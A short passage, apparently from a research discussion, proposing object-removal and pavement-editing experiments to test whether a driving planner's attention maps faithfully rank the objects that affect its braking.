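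A larger effect for the crossing car would show that the planner now uses it, but a better explanation also requires the attention scores to rank objects by their effects. Researchers would need to remove the other objects too, including those outside the target, and calculate the rank correlation between attention and effect for each copy. If the effects grew while the correlation stayed the same, the training would have improved the driving without making the explanation more reliable. For the left turn in AEGIS, they should also change the pavement. If that still altered the agent's braking after gaze training, the agent would still be using a spurious cue that its attention map no longer showed.

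Training runs differ, so each version of the planner needs several separately trained copies. Zhuang and colleagues already trained five agents per method in their simulator, and running those saved agents on edited images would require no new training or human data.
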